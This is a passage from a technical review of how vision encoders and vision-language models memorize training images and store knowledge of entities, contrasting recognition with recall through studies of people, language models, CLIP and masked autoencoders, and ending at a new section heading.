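A test for entity knowledge would compare objects in an encoder's training data with similar objects that were not in it. Researchers could take two sets of statues, A and B, matched for size, style and the number of available photographs. They would train one encoder on photographs of set A and another on photographs of set B, keeping everything else the same. They would then test both encoders on new photographs of the statues, taken at different times and from different angles.

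If R is the retrieval score, the benefit of having seen an object is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\big\{[R_f(A)-R_g(A)]+[R_g(B)-R_f(B)]\big\}$$

Suppose f scores 70% on A and 62% on B, while g scores 64% on A and 66% on B (invented figures). Then f beats g by 6 points on A, g beats f by 4 points on B, and E is the average of the two differences, 5 points. Comparing both encoders on the same statues cancels any difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two differences cancels any general advantage of one encoder, as it does for SSLMem.

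A clear gain on new photographs would be good evidence of entity knowledge, because memory of the training photographs alone should not carry over to a different view. The researchers would also need to change the backgrounds, since an encoder might have learned a street corner instead of the statue. They could vary the number of training photographs per statue to find out whether one is enough.

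No study found in the search has made this comparison with a self-supervised encoder. Retraining the largest encoders would be expensive, but the experiment could start with a small network and a few hundred statues.

The closest evidence is a breakdown of ILIAS scores by type of object. DINOv2 scores lower than SigLIP overall but higher on architecture and sculptures, and Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues suggest that the landmark and art collections in its training data may explain this. ILIAS does not record which of its objects DINOv2 had seen, so the scores can't show whether the model stored those objects or only learned to tell similar ones apart. Many of the landmarks in the training data must be older than the buildings in ILIAS, so the advantage on architecture seems more likely to come from practice in telling other buildings apart than from knowledge of the tested ones.

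## Is what an encoder does recognition or cued recall?

Most tests of an encoder's memory are recognition tests, in which a tester presents a whole image and tries to determine whether it was in the encoder's training data. The déjà vu test is closer to cued recall because the cue leaves out the answer, but the answer comes from labelled photographs outside the encoder. Only vision models that predict pixels can produce missing image content themselves, and a limited search found no study showing that they restore details specific to one training image.

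### Recognition and recall in people

*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Endel Tulving compared recognition with cued recall. People studied a list of words and then received cue words. Each cue was either identical to a listed word, associated with one, rhymed with one, or unrelated to the list. In the recognition task, people decided whether the cue itself had been on the list. In the recall task, they used the cue to remember a listed word. For example, "table" might remind them of "chair".

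Immediately after studying, people recognised 78% of the copied words and wrongly accepted 8% to 15% of the other cues. An unrelated cue led them to recall a listed word 4% of the time. An associated cue raised this to 54%, but even then they recalled less than they recognised.

People are especially good at recognising pictures. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five people 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. He then presented pairs of one old and one new photograph, and they chose the more familiar one. They made an average of 27.2 errors in 160 trials, which is 83% correct. Someone who remembered nothing would still be right half the time, so Standing counted each error as a sign of two forgotten pictures:

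$$M=S\,\frac{T-2E}{T}$$

Here S is the number of pictures studied, T the number of trials, E the number of errors and M the estimated number remembered. The result is 10,000 × (160 − 54.4)/160, or 6,600 pictures.

Standing's photographs differed so much that people might have remembered only the general subject of each. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) tested this by showing people pictures of 2,500 objects, once each for three seconds. People then chose the old picture over a new one 92.5% of the time when the new one showed a kind of object they hadn't been shown, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. So they must have remembered many details.

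Recall is much harder than recognition. In another experiment, Standing showed people 200 photographs and gave them 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They recalled about 52, but a recognition test afterwards indicated that they remembered about 175. They had no cues during the recall test, so cued recall might have given a higher figure.

A vague description such as "old man with a beard" can be correct without any memory of a particular photograph, so Standing also checked how often descriptions matched by chance. About 13% fitted some picture in a set of 200 that the participants had not studied, and he adjusted the recall score for this. The reference model in the déjà vu test serves the same purpose.

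### Why recognition is the more lenient test

An old-or-new answer distinguishes two possibilities, so it carries at most 1 bit of information, compared with about 10 bits for naming one of 1,000 equally likely classes.

Imperfect answers carry less. If a share p of the answers is correct and the errors are spread evenly over the other N − 1 options, the average information per answer is

$$I=\log_2 N+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{N-1}$$

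With two options and Standing's 83% accuracy, this gives 0.34 bits per answer, and perfect accuracy would give 1 bit. With 1,000 options, 17% accuracy gives 1.04 bits. A naming test with mostly wrong answers can therefore provide slightly more information per answer than a perfect score on a two-option recognition test.

The number of options does not fully explain why recognition is easier than recall. Standing also had people study 100 pictures and then find one old picture among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 alternatives. The estimated number remembered stayed between 87 and 97, with no steady decline as the alternatives increased, even though a choice among 32 can carry 5 bits. In each test, people could compare the old picture with their memory, whereas in recall they had to produce the content themselves. A faint memory of red and wet pavement might be enough to pick out the umbrella photograph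 but not to describe it.

Many one-bit answers can together be evidence of a large amount of stored information. Brady and colleagues used a model in which memory assigns each picture a random code and confuses two pictures only if their codes match. Under this model, the accuracy they measured would require 13.8 bits per object, or 17.8 bits including the details that distinguish similar objects. These figures describe how many distinct codes memory would need, not how much of each picture's appearance it holds.

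The same reasoning applies to encoders. If a test could reliably separate thousands of training images from similar new ones, the encoder would have to hold a lot of information about the training images. But this would not show that anyone could recover the rest of an image from part of it.

### Language models on both kinds of test

Chauvet gave Tulving's test to Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, using lists of 48 words. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model recognised every listed word and rejected every cue that wasn't on the list. When given an associated cue, it produced a listed word 49% of the time, close to the human figure.

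When the list came in an earlier message of the conversation instead, the model accepted 46% of the listed words and 41% to 50% of the others, so it could not tell them apart. In the recall task, the model never gave a listed word when the cue was itself a listed word.

These results come from a single model and provide little evidence about stored memory. Chauvet put the words in the prompt and did not train the model on them, so the test measures how well the model uses text in its prompt. A comparison with encoders would have to test information that the model learned in training and stored in its weights.

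Orhan (2023) ran such a test in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*. He trained 19 language models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts that the models had not seen. For recognition, he paired each sentence with a new one and counted the model as correct if its loss was lower on the studied sentence. The new sentence could be unrelated, a paraphrase, or a copy with one word changed, such as "duty" for "obligation". For recall, he gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and let it write the rest.

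| Times each sentence was shown | Recognition | Recall of ordinary sentences | Recall of random word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high in almost all models | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| 2 | Near perfect in all models | Very high in the best models | Near chance |
| 3 | Near perfect in all models | Near perfect in most models | High in the best models |

The recall score measures overlap with the whole sentence, including the half that Orhan supplied, so a completion with nothing right scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

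Orhan's models also recognised sentences better than people did. Standing cites an earlier experiment by Roger Shepard in which people chose the studied sentence 88% of the time. All of the models scored higher after one exposure, although Orhan's sentences were longer and more complex than Shepard's.

Recall also faded before recognition. Orhan trained GPT-J on the study sentences three times and then on unrelated news sentences. Recall fell sharply within about ten training updates, while recognition of ordinary sentences held up much better. For sequences of random words, recall dropped to chance, but the model could still distinguish studied sequences from new ones. Its weights therefore still held information that the recall test did not detect.

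The same pattern appears with facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They worded each fact ten ways so that the models could not succeed merely by repeating a sentence. They asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was right. Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to produce them. Later training on unrelated facts also harmed production more than judgment.

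Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A positive result on a recognition test can therefore reflect an earlier association that the model no longer reproduces.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often language models fail to answer questions about facts they have stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply the answer when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions, two in each direction. For Oasis, two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band.

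GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The storage test is also a form of cued recall, with a much fuller cue.

The results for reversed questions are harder to attribute to the definitions. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 gave the correct answer in 82.9% of cases when questions followed the order of the original text, and in 74% when they reversed that order. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models tested. The models could recognise the missing name more reliably than they could produce it.

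Sometimes a very small hint is enough for a language model to correct a wrong answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models and, when a model answered a question wrongly, gave it the first token of the correct answer. Among answers with at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

The first token reveals part of the answer, so a correct completion might be a good guess. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they held some information about the right answer, although they rarely produced its first token without help.

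Sok and colleagues connect these results to a principle from Tulving's work, that a cue helps to the extent that it matches what memory has stored. If this also holds for encoders, a failed test with one crop of a photograph is weak evidence that the encoder has stored nothing. A patch of sky might not lead the encoder to the hidden dam, even though a patch of water from the same photograph would.

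### An image model on the human test

In *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, Orhan (2022) gave the test by Brady and colleagues to Image GPT, a self-supervised model that learns to predict an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Orhan trained the model on the 2,500 object pictures, then presented it with pairs of old and new pictures. He counted the model as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the old picture.

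After a single exposure, a version of Image GPT already trained on ImageNet was right 53.2% of the time, close to chance. It needed about ten exposures to match people. The comparisons Image GPT got wrong most often also differed from those people got wrong. After ten exposures, a version first trained on videos from cameras worn by young children was right 82.5% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, and about 96% of the time when it showed a similar object or the same object in another state.

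People showed the opposite pattern, and Orhan leaves the difference unexplained. One possible reason is that the model assigns higher probabilities to simple pictures. A new picture of a plain white plate could then get a higher probability than a studied picture of a bicycle. Two pictures of the same bicycle are about equally complex, so complexity would affect their probabilities by a similar amount. Subtracting the probabilities the model assigned before studying the pictures from those it assigned afterward would test this explanation.

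Image GPT needed ten exposures, whereas one was enough for language models, but this doesn't establish that networks remember images less easily than text. In the language study, Orhan searched for the training settings that gave the best memory, while in the image study he used one setting throughout. The language models were also larger, and they had 600 sentences to remember rather than 2,500 pictures.

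Orhan tested only recognition in the image study and left recall to future work. Image GPT could be tested for recall in almost the same way as the language models, by giving it the top half of a studied picture and having it predict the rest.

### Sorting the vision tests

Tulving's comparison varies the cue and the response. The table lists both for the vision tests and, for comparison, for a language model's recall of a fact. Its last column gives the method for separating memory from what an encoder or model could infer in other ways.

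| Test | Cue | Answer | Who reads it out | Control for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A whole image | In the training set or not | A threshold or separate classifier | Comparison with images outside the training set |
| SSLMem | Two views of an image | How much closer training placed them | A distance calculation | A second encoder trained without the image |
| Instance retrieval | A new picture of an object | Matching pictures in the gallery | A similarity search | Usually none |
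| Déjà vu test | A piece of background | The class of the hidden object | A vote among labelled photographs | A reference model or background classifier |
| Masked-patch completion | The visible patches | The hidden pixels | A decoder | Comparison with new images |
| Factual recall in a language model | An unfinished sentence | The missing words | The language model | Exclusion of facts that are easy to guess |

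Membership inference is recognition, because the cue is a copy of the item and the answer is "old" or "new". A separate program, not the encoder, gives that answer. SSLMem gives a graded score instead of an old-or-new answer.

Instance retrieval is matching to a sample. The gallery supplies a picture of the object, so the test need not involve memory.

An encoder can support recognition without storing the memories itself. *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of human memory meant to predict when people will notice that a picture has appeared before. The model reduces each picture's embedding from a frozen CLIP encoder to eight numbers and stores them as a point in space. The stored points drift randomly over time, which represents forgetting. If a new picture falls close enough to any stored point,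 the model predicts that the person will report having seen it.

This predicts people's answers well on four large datasets, yet the encoder's weights never change. All the memories are in the stored points, much as a search system's record of statues is in its gallery. In *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders*, Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil (2025) used encoder features to predict which pictures people remember. This is also evidence about human memory, not about what the encoders have stored.

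The déjà vu test resembles cued recall. The patch of water doesn't contain the dam, so the encoder must supply the link between them. The vote can return only the 1,000 classes of the labelled photographs, but the test still differs from multiple-choice recognition, where the studied item is one of the options. The labelled photographs of dams all show dams other than the hidden one.

The cue is still unusually generous, because it is an exact piece of the training image. The cue in Orhan's sentence test is similar: the exact first half of a sentence the model has studied. Both tests therefore measure whether part of a training item leads to the rest. The main difference is that the language model writes the missing half, while the encoder's embedding only points to a region where the tester has placed labelled photographs.

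### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder comes closest to recalling an image unaided, because it produces the missing pixels with its own decoder. If it restored a masked red umbrella from the surrounding wet pavement, with nothing visible to indicate the colour, that would be cued recall in much the same sense as completing a studied sentence.

Producing plausible pixels is not enough, because a model can fill in grass or sky from general knowledge. An MAE's training also favours cautious answers. Its loss is the squared difference between predicted and true pixels, and the prediction that keeps this lowest on average is the mean of all the possibilities:

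$$\hat h(v)=\mathbb{E}[\,h\mid v\,]$$

where v is the visible part of the image, h is a hidden pixel value and ĥ is the prediction. Suppose a quarter of the umbrellas in similar scenes are red, with a red value of 200, and the others are black, with a value of 20 (invented figures). A model with no memory of the photograph should predict 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 20, or 65, which is a dark and muddy red. If a model that had trained on the photograph predicted 180, its squared error would be 400 instead of 18,225. A gap that large on an unpredictable detail would be strong evidence of recall.

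The existing evidence is less specific. Li and colleagues could often identify an MAE's training images because the model rebuilt them with lower error than new images. But they averaged the error over each image, so the lower error could come from restoring a few details well or from rebuilding texture slightly better everywhere.

Li and colleagues also trained encoders with different shares of each image hidden. On CIFAR-10, their test was right 52.3% of the time with 10% of the patches hidden during training, and 76.4% with 90% hidden. We would expect this rise if models rely more on memory when they see less of an image. But on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy stayed between 69% and 74% with no steady trend, so the explanation doesn't cover both datasets. Hiding more patches also makes new images harder to rebuild, which could by itself widen the gap between new images and training images.

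The decoder in these experiments affects how far the completion counts as the model's own. Li and colleagues used a substitute decoder, so an outside program produced the pixels, much as outside photographs supply the label in the déjà vu test. But the substitute decoder had never trained on the tested images, so the lower error on training images must come from information in the encoder.

A direct test would mask an object in a photograph and have two masked autoencoders reconstruct it, one trained with that photograph and one without it. Judges who had not seen the photograph could describe each model's reconstruction of the object, and researchers could check the descriptions against the original photograph and a set of others, as Standing did with people. A limited search found no such test.

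### Failure to recall or failure to report

Someone could object that the divide between recognition and recall comes from the output format. An encoder that doesn't produce "umbrella" from a patch of pavement may have no way to output what it has stored.

The language-model results make this a serious objection. Orhan's model recognised random word sequences that it could no longer complete, and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to produce many facts they had stored. If a network trained to answer in words can hold information it doesn't produce, an encoder could hold much more such information.

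Both kinds of output also come from comparing vectors. At its last step, a typical language model compares an internal vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives the best matches the highest probabilities. The déjà vu test compares an embedding with those of labelled photographs. The language model learns its token vectors in training, whereas the tester supplies the photographs. The language model therefore relies less on outside material, but this doesn't mean that its weights store a different kind of information.

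However, the objection could excuse any negative result, because one can always say that the right way to read the encoder has not been found. A more powerful model used to read the encoder may also supply the answer itself. For example, a language model attached to an encoder could produce "Paris" from its own weights once it had received enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by using a detail that nobody can infer. Researchers could paste one of four objects, such as an umbrella or a bicycle, onto each of several thousand photographs, choosing the object at random. The background would then contain no clue to the object, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The experiment would have five steps:

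1. Train an encoder f on these photographs and an encoder g, with the same design, on other photographs.
2. For each encoder, train a small reader to name the object from an embedding. Give it whole photographs and separate background pieces from half of the altered set, and keep the other half for testing.
3. Check that the reader can name the object from the embedding of a whole test photograph.
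4. Test recall by giving the reader only the embedding of the background piece.
5. Test recognition by checking whether the encoder places the background closer to the correct object than to one of the other three.

Because the objects are random, practice on the first half can't teach the reader which object belongs to a background in the second half. It can only learn how the encoder represents such links. The fifth step needs no reader, and its result could be scored as

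$$\Delta=[s_f(b,o)-s_f(b,o')]-[s_g(b,o)-s_g(b,o')]$$

where s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, b is the background, o is the correct object and o′ is another object. If f gives similarities of 0.48 and 0.30, and g gives 0.33 and 0.31 (invented figures), Δ is 0.18 − 0.02, or 0.16. A positive average over many photographs would show that f has stored the pairings.

| Reader names object from whole photograph | Reader names object from background | Encoder f favours correct object | Most likely explanation |
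|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes or no | The reader does not work, so the recall test is uninformative |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The background retrieves the object, and an outside reader can report it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The encoder stored a link that supports recognition but not recall with this reader |
| Yes | No | No | There is no sign that the encoder stored the link |

The third outcome would leave some doubt, because a better reader might still succeed. Researchers could test this by measuring recall as they make the reader larger and train it more. If recall stayed at 25% while recognition remained strong, a reporting failure would be a less convincing explanation.

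Researchers could also test a language model under the same restriction as the encoder. They would train it on random pairings of invented names and objects, then ignore its word output and give its internal vectors to a reader the same size as the encoder's. If the language model still recalled far more pairings than the encoder after equal exposure, the output format could not explain the difference.

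## What changes when an encoder learns from images paired with text?

Captions can give an encoder the names of particular people and places, which images alone rarely provide. Encoders such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned images, store links between names and faces, and these links carry over from one photograph of a person to others. Such links are closer to a language model's knowledge of a named entity than anything found so far in encoders trained on images alone.

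CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings can be compared directly. Its loss works like SimCLR's, except that each image is paired with its caption instead of a second view of the same image. Training moves the image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

Pairing images with text changes how training treats two photographs of the Eiffel Tower. SimCLR pushes their embeddings apart. CLIP also pushes each photograph's embedding away from that of the other's caption. But if both captions contain "Eiffel Tower", the text encoder tends to give them similar embeddings, so both photographs move towards the same region. A shared name can therefore train the network to treat two photographs as related, which none of the tasks without captions does.

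### A caption as the cue

CLIP has no decoder, so it can't generate text or images that show what it has memorized, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points out. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri got around this in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* by adapting the déjà vu test to use a caption as the cue instead of part of an image's background.

The test relies on captions leaving things out. One picture they use has a caption about workers making dishes in a commercial kitchen. An automatic object detector, Detic, lists 16 kinds of object in it, including an apron, a soda can and a ketchup bottle. The test of such a pair has four steps:

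1. Train one CLIP model on a set of pairs that includes this one (the target), and another on a separate set (the reference).
2. Embed the caption with each model and find the images closest to it in a public collection that neither model trained on.
3. Use Detic to list the objects in the retrieved images.
4. Compare each list with the objects in the training image.

If the target model retrieves kitchens with soda cans and ketchup bottles, and the reference model retrieves kitchens without them, the target model has probably kept something from the training image that its caption does not mention.

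Two scores summarise the match. Precision is the share of the kinds of object in the retrieved images that also appear in the training image, and recall is the share of the kinds in the training image that also appear in the retrieved images. In an invented example, the training image contains 16 kinds of object, the retrieved kitchens contain 20, and 8 appear in both. Precision is then 8/20, or 0.4, and recall is 8/16, or 0.5.

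The researchers then counted the pairs for which the target model had the higher precision and subtracted the number for which the reference model did. Without memorization, the difference would be about zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs from the web, it was 9.1% of all pairs, and the same calculation for recall gave 9.2%.

The average effect was small, with a gap of 0.034 between the two models' recall distributions. If this is the area between the cumulative curves, as its name suggests, it equals the difference in average recall. For the kitchen picture, that would be about half an object out of 16.

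A few pairs showed a much stronger effect. The researchers ranked captions by how close the nearest public image was, which doesn't require the training image. Among the ten highest-ranked pairs, the gaps in precision and recall could exceed 0.3. These are extreme cases out of 10 million, so they show how strong the memory can be but not how often it is that strong.

Memorization fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, although the models trained for 200 passes in each case. Meehan and colleagues had found no such fall between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, possibly because the CLIP experiment covered a much wider range of sizes. The CLIP network had about 151 million weights throughout, so the number of weights per pair dropped from about 150 to 3. DINOv3 has a similar ratio, about four weights per image, and Jayaraman and colleagues still detected memorization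 at 50 million pairs. But their 200 passes may be many more than DINOv3 made.

Detic makes mistakes, such as labelling polar bears as jaguarundis, a kind of wild cat. The researchers argue that consistent mistakes don't change the gap between the two models because they affect both equally. Released vision-language models have no reference model, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues extended their one-model test to them. They found that these models generally memorize less than similar models trained on part of the data.

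The cue in the caption test is easier to obtain than the cue in the image-only test, because a person could know or guess a caption without having any of the picture's pixels. The cue is also verbal, like a prompt to a language model, although the experiment used exact training captions and did not test rewordings.

### Which pairs CLIP memorizes most

*Captured by Captions* measures memorization without an object detector or a public collection. Its score, CLIPMem, extends SSLMem from two views of an image to an image I and its caption T. For a model f, the alignment of the pair is

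$$A(f)=\mathrm{sim}(I,T)-\mathbb{E}_{t}[\mathrm{sim}(I,t)]-\mathbb{E}_{i}[\mathrm{sim}(i,T)]$$

where sim compares the embeddings that f produces, and t and i are captions and images from pairs that no model in the experiment trained on. A pair is well aligned if the image and caption are close to each other and far from everything else. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f)-A(g)$$

with f trained on the pair and g trained without it. Suppose f gives the pair a similarity of 0.8 and g gives it 0.4, and both give an average of 0.1 for each comparison with outside pairs (invented figures). The alignments are 0.6 and 0.2, and CLIPMem is 0.4.

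The researchers trained CLIP models on COCO, a collection of pictures with five human-written captions each. The most memorized pairs tended to have wrong or imprecise captions, and the next most memorized tended to have unusual pictures. To test the effect of wrong captions, they shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs they were scoring. The shuffled pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others.

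As with Feldman's wrongly labelled examples, the model can match a randomly assigned caption to its picture only by storing the link.

CLIP and image-only encoders seem to remember different pictures. The researchers trained a DINO encoder on the same pictures as CLIP and used SSLMem to find the 500 that each vision encoder memorized most. Only 47 pictures were on both lists. Two random selections of 500 from 5,000 would share 50 on average, so the overlap is no greater than chance. An ordinary photograph with a strange caption can be hard for CLIP but easy for DINO, which never receives the caption.

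The paper also concludes that CLIP's text encoder memorizes more than its image encoder, but the evidence is weak. The text encoder scores 0.209 on SSLMem and the image encoder scores 0.168. The "views" of a text were five separately written captions, while the views of an image were crops of one picture, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The paper also reports 0.209 for the image encoder in another experiment. Both of the image encoder's scores are below DINO's 0.279.

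### Does reducing memorization cost accuracy?

Jayaraman and colleagues randomly hid some of the words in each caption during training. This greatly reduced memorization but slightly lowered zero-shot accuracy, the share of ImageNet photographs that CLIP matches to the correct category name without training on labelled examples. In *Captured by Captions*, giving each picture several captions also reduced memorization, but it raised the accuracy of a linear probe.

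| Change to training | Memorization before and after | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide 30% of each caption | 9.1% → 3.4% (precision test) | 25.2 → 24.1 (zero-shot) |
| Five captions per picture | 0.438 → 0.423 (CLIPMem) | 63.1 → 64.9 (linear probe) |
| Five captions and five generated pictures | 0.438 → 0.417 (CLIPMem) | 63.1 → 64.8 (linear probe) |

*Captured by Captions* suggests that hiding words lowers accuracy because the damaged captions no longer resemble ordinary text. A simpler explanation is that hiding words removes information and extra captions add it. In the table, memorization as measured by CLIPMem fell by only 3% to 5% of its original value, compared with over 60% on the precision test, although the two scores measure different things.

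Other experiments suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it appears. In *Captured by Captions*, adding random noise to the caption embeddings also reduced memorization and improved accuracy, without any new captions. Jayaraman and colleagues got a similar result by strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights. So whether accuracy falls seems to depend more on the method than on the reduction in memorization.

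The type of memorized pair matters too. In *Captured by Captions*, retraining without up to 100 of the most memorized COCO pairs raised accuracy sharply compared with removing random pairs. The advantage disappeared somewhere between 400 and 800 removed pairs, and removing more memorized pairs after that did more harm than removing random ones. The paper suggests that the first pairs removed mostly had bad captions, while later ones had unusual pictures that help the model learn. This would explain why removing memorized images from an MAE's training set only did harm, since an MAE trains without captions.

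### From a face to a name

Wrong captions show that CLIP can store an arbitrary link between one picture and one text. A person's name is also arbitrary, because nothing in the face indicates it, but it can apply to many pictures. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested whether CLIP models learn to link names to faces.

They gave a model up to 30 photographs of one person and 1,000 possible names, including the correct one. They put each name into 21 sentence templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. For photograph x_m and template p_n, the model's choice is the name whose completed sentence lies closest to the photograph:

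$$\hat z_{m,n}=\arg\max_{z}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\mathrm{img}}(x_m),\,f_{\mathrm{txt}}(p_n\oplus z)\big)$$

Here z is a candidate name and ⊕ means inserting it into the template. For each template, the predicted name is the one chosen for the most photographs. The test classifies the person as being in the training data if the predicted name is correct for at least one template.

The most informative experiment used Conceptual Captions, a collection of 2.8 million pictures with captions that replace people's names with words such as "actor". Hintersdorf and colleagues used face recognition to check whether actors from their test were already in the collection. They then added pictures of 100 people with their names, left out another 100 people, and trained new models with 1 to 75 pictures per person.

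The test correctly identified over 95% of the people in the training data when given 75 pictures of each person, about two-thirds when given 10, and 24.9% when given one.

Narrowing down names from someone's apparent sex or origin seems to explain little of this. A model could do that for people it had never trained on, but in the experiment with 75 pictures per person, the test wrongly concluded that fewer than 1.8% of the people left out of training had been in the data. Success also rose with more training pictures, which points to learning from those pictures.

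The test photographs came from a separate collection, so the links must hold across different pictures of a face. Both collections came from the web, so some test photographs could have been copies of training pictures, but one or two copies among 30 would rarely decide the vote. For about a quarter of the people, one captioned training photograph was enough for the model to connect other photographs of them to their name, so image memory and entity knowledge can evidently have the same origin.

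Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They chose people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 of its captions, and the test detected over 69% of them. It raised no false alarms for the eight people tested who were not in the data, but a test with a 31% false alarm rate would also raise none in a group that small about one time in twenty. The smaller, controlled experiment is therefore better evidence.

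These results meet more of the requirements for a stored fact than the retrieval results for landmarks and statues, where an encoder can succeed by comparing pictures. A printed or typed name doesn't look like a face, so the link between them must be in the model's weights. The experiment also compared people who were in the training data with people who weren't, and no such comparison turned up for encoders trained on images alone.

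This test is still weaker than asking a language model for a fact, because the researchers supply the 1,000 names and the model only has to recognize the right one, not recall it. The test also covers only the link between a person and their name, so a correct match doesn't show whether the model knows where the person was born or what they do.

### Neurons for people

Some links between names and appearances involve single neurons in CLIP's image encoder. In 2005, neuroscientists led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported human neurons that responded to one particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and the person's written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP. The image encoder receives the written name as a picture of the printed word, so CLIP's text encoder plays no part in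 the response.

One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and the printed word "spider". Another responds to Donald Trump, including caricatures of him and his political slogans. Of the images that activated this neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to him. He was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

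A single rare visual feature is unlikely to explain these responses, although it could explain a high UnitMem score. A face, a caricature and a row of printed letters have little in common visually, so the neuron must have learned from training that they belong together.

These neurons still don't store separate facts. The Trump neuron also responds, more weakly, to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The Spider-Man neuron is linked to Peter Parker, the character's secret identity, but it also responds to villains from the films, so a strong response doesn't distinguish who Spider-Man is from whom he fights. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares such neurons to topics, with the person as the strongest member of a group of associated things.

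CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons, rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. The same may be true of places. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognised the researchers' personal photographs of San Francisco, although they could not find a neuron for the city. The lack of a dedicated neuron is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has no knowledge of an entity.

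For DINOv3, the evidence of links between printed names and pictures covers only categories, not individual people or landmarks.

### Recognising the thing, then recalling the fact

When a vision-language model answers a factual question about a picture, the image encoder should provide enough information to identify the subject, and the language model should supply the fact.

The benchmark by Venhoff and colleagues tests only the second step by leaving out subjects that a system misidentifies. It uses pictures from Wikipedia and questions written by GPT-4.1, such as who invented the pictured object. Each system answered 1,000 valid questions. Where possible, the researchers compared each system with its backbone, the language model it was built from. The backbone received the subject's name in text.

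The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 14 systems. For the last two columns, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o have no separate backbone, so the same model answered both versions.

| System | From name | From picture | From name, with reasoning | From picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
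| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The first two systems lost 16 to 18 points when a picture replaced the name, even though they had identified the picture's subject. The gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 2 points, which could be chance with 1,000 questions, and Gemma 3 had none. The size of the gap depends on how developers train the system.

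Venhoff and colleagues attribute the large gaps to the order in which the language model processes information. In the LLaVA systems, the subject's identity seems to emerge only in the middle or later layers, after the early feed-forward layers that normally add facts about a named subject. In support of this, linear probes could identify the subject of a picture from every layer of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but worked poorly in the early layers of three LLaVA systems. However, the probes distinguished 50 ImageNet categories, so they don't show directly when the identity of a particular glacier or building emerges.

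If this account is correct, reasoning step by step should help, because a model that writes down the name can then process it as text. Step-by-step reasoning closed the gap for GPT-4o and nearly closed it for Pixtral-Large, but did little for LLaVA-MORE-8B.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found an even larger gap. They tested seven models on two versions of each question. One version named the subject and came with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The other showed the subject and referred to it only as the thing in the image. They kept a question only if the model could identify the subject, could answer correctly when given both the name and the picture, and could not guess the answer without either.

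The models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly when given the name and 42.05% when given the picture. The selection somewhat favours the named version, because it kept only questions the model had already answered correctly with the name present. But it also ensures that the model had the necessary knowledge, so the low score from pictures is hard to attribute to missing facts.

Ashok and colleagues seem to have found a general difficulty in using what a picture shows, which also affects recall of facts. Part of the gap has nothing to do with knowledge of named entities. The subjects included landmarks, but also foods, animals and handwritten digits. When the models had to add to a digit or multiply it, they were right 98.66% of the time if the question contained the digit and 31.28% of the time if they had to read it from a picture.

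### Which step fails

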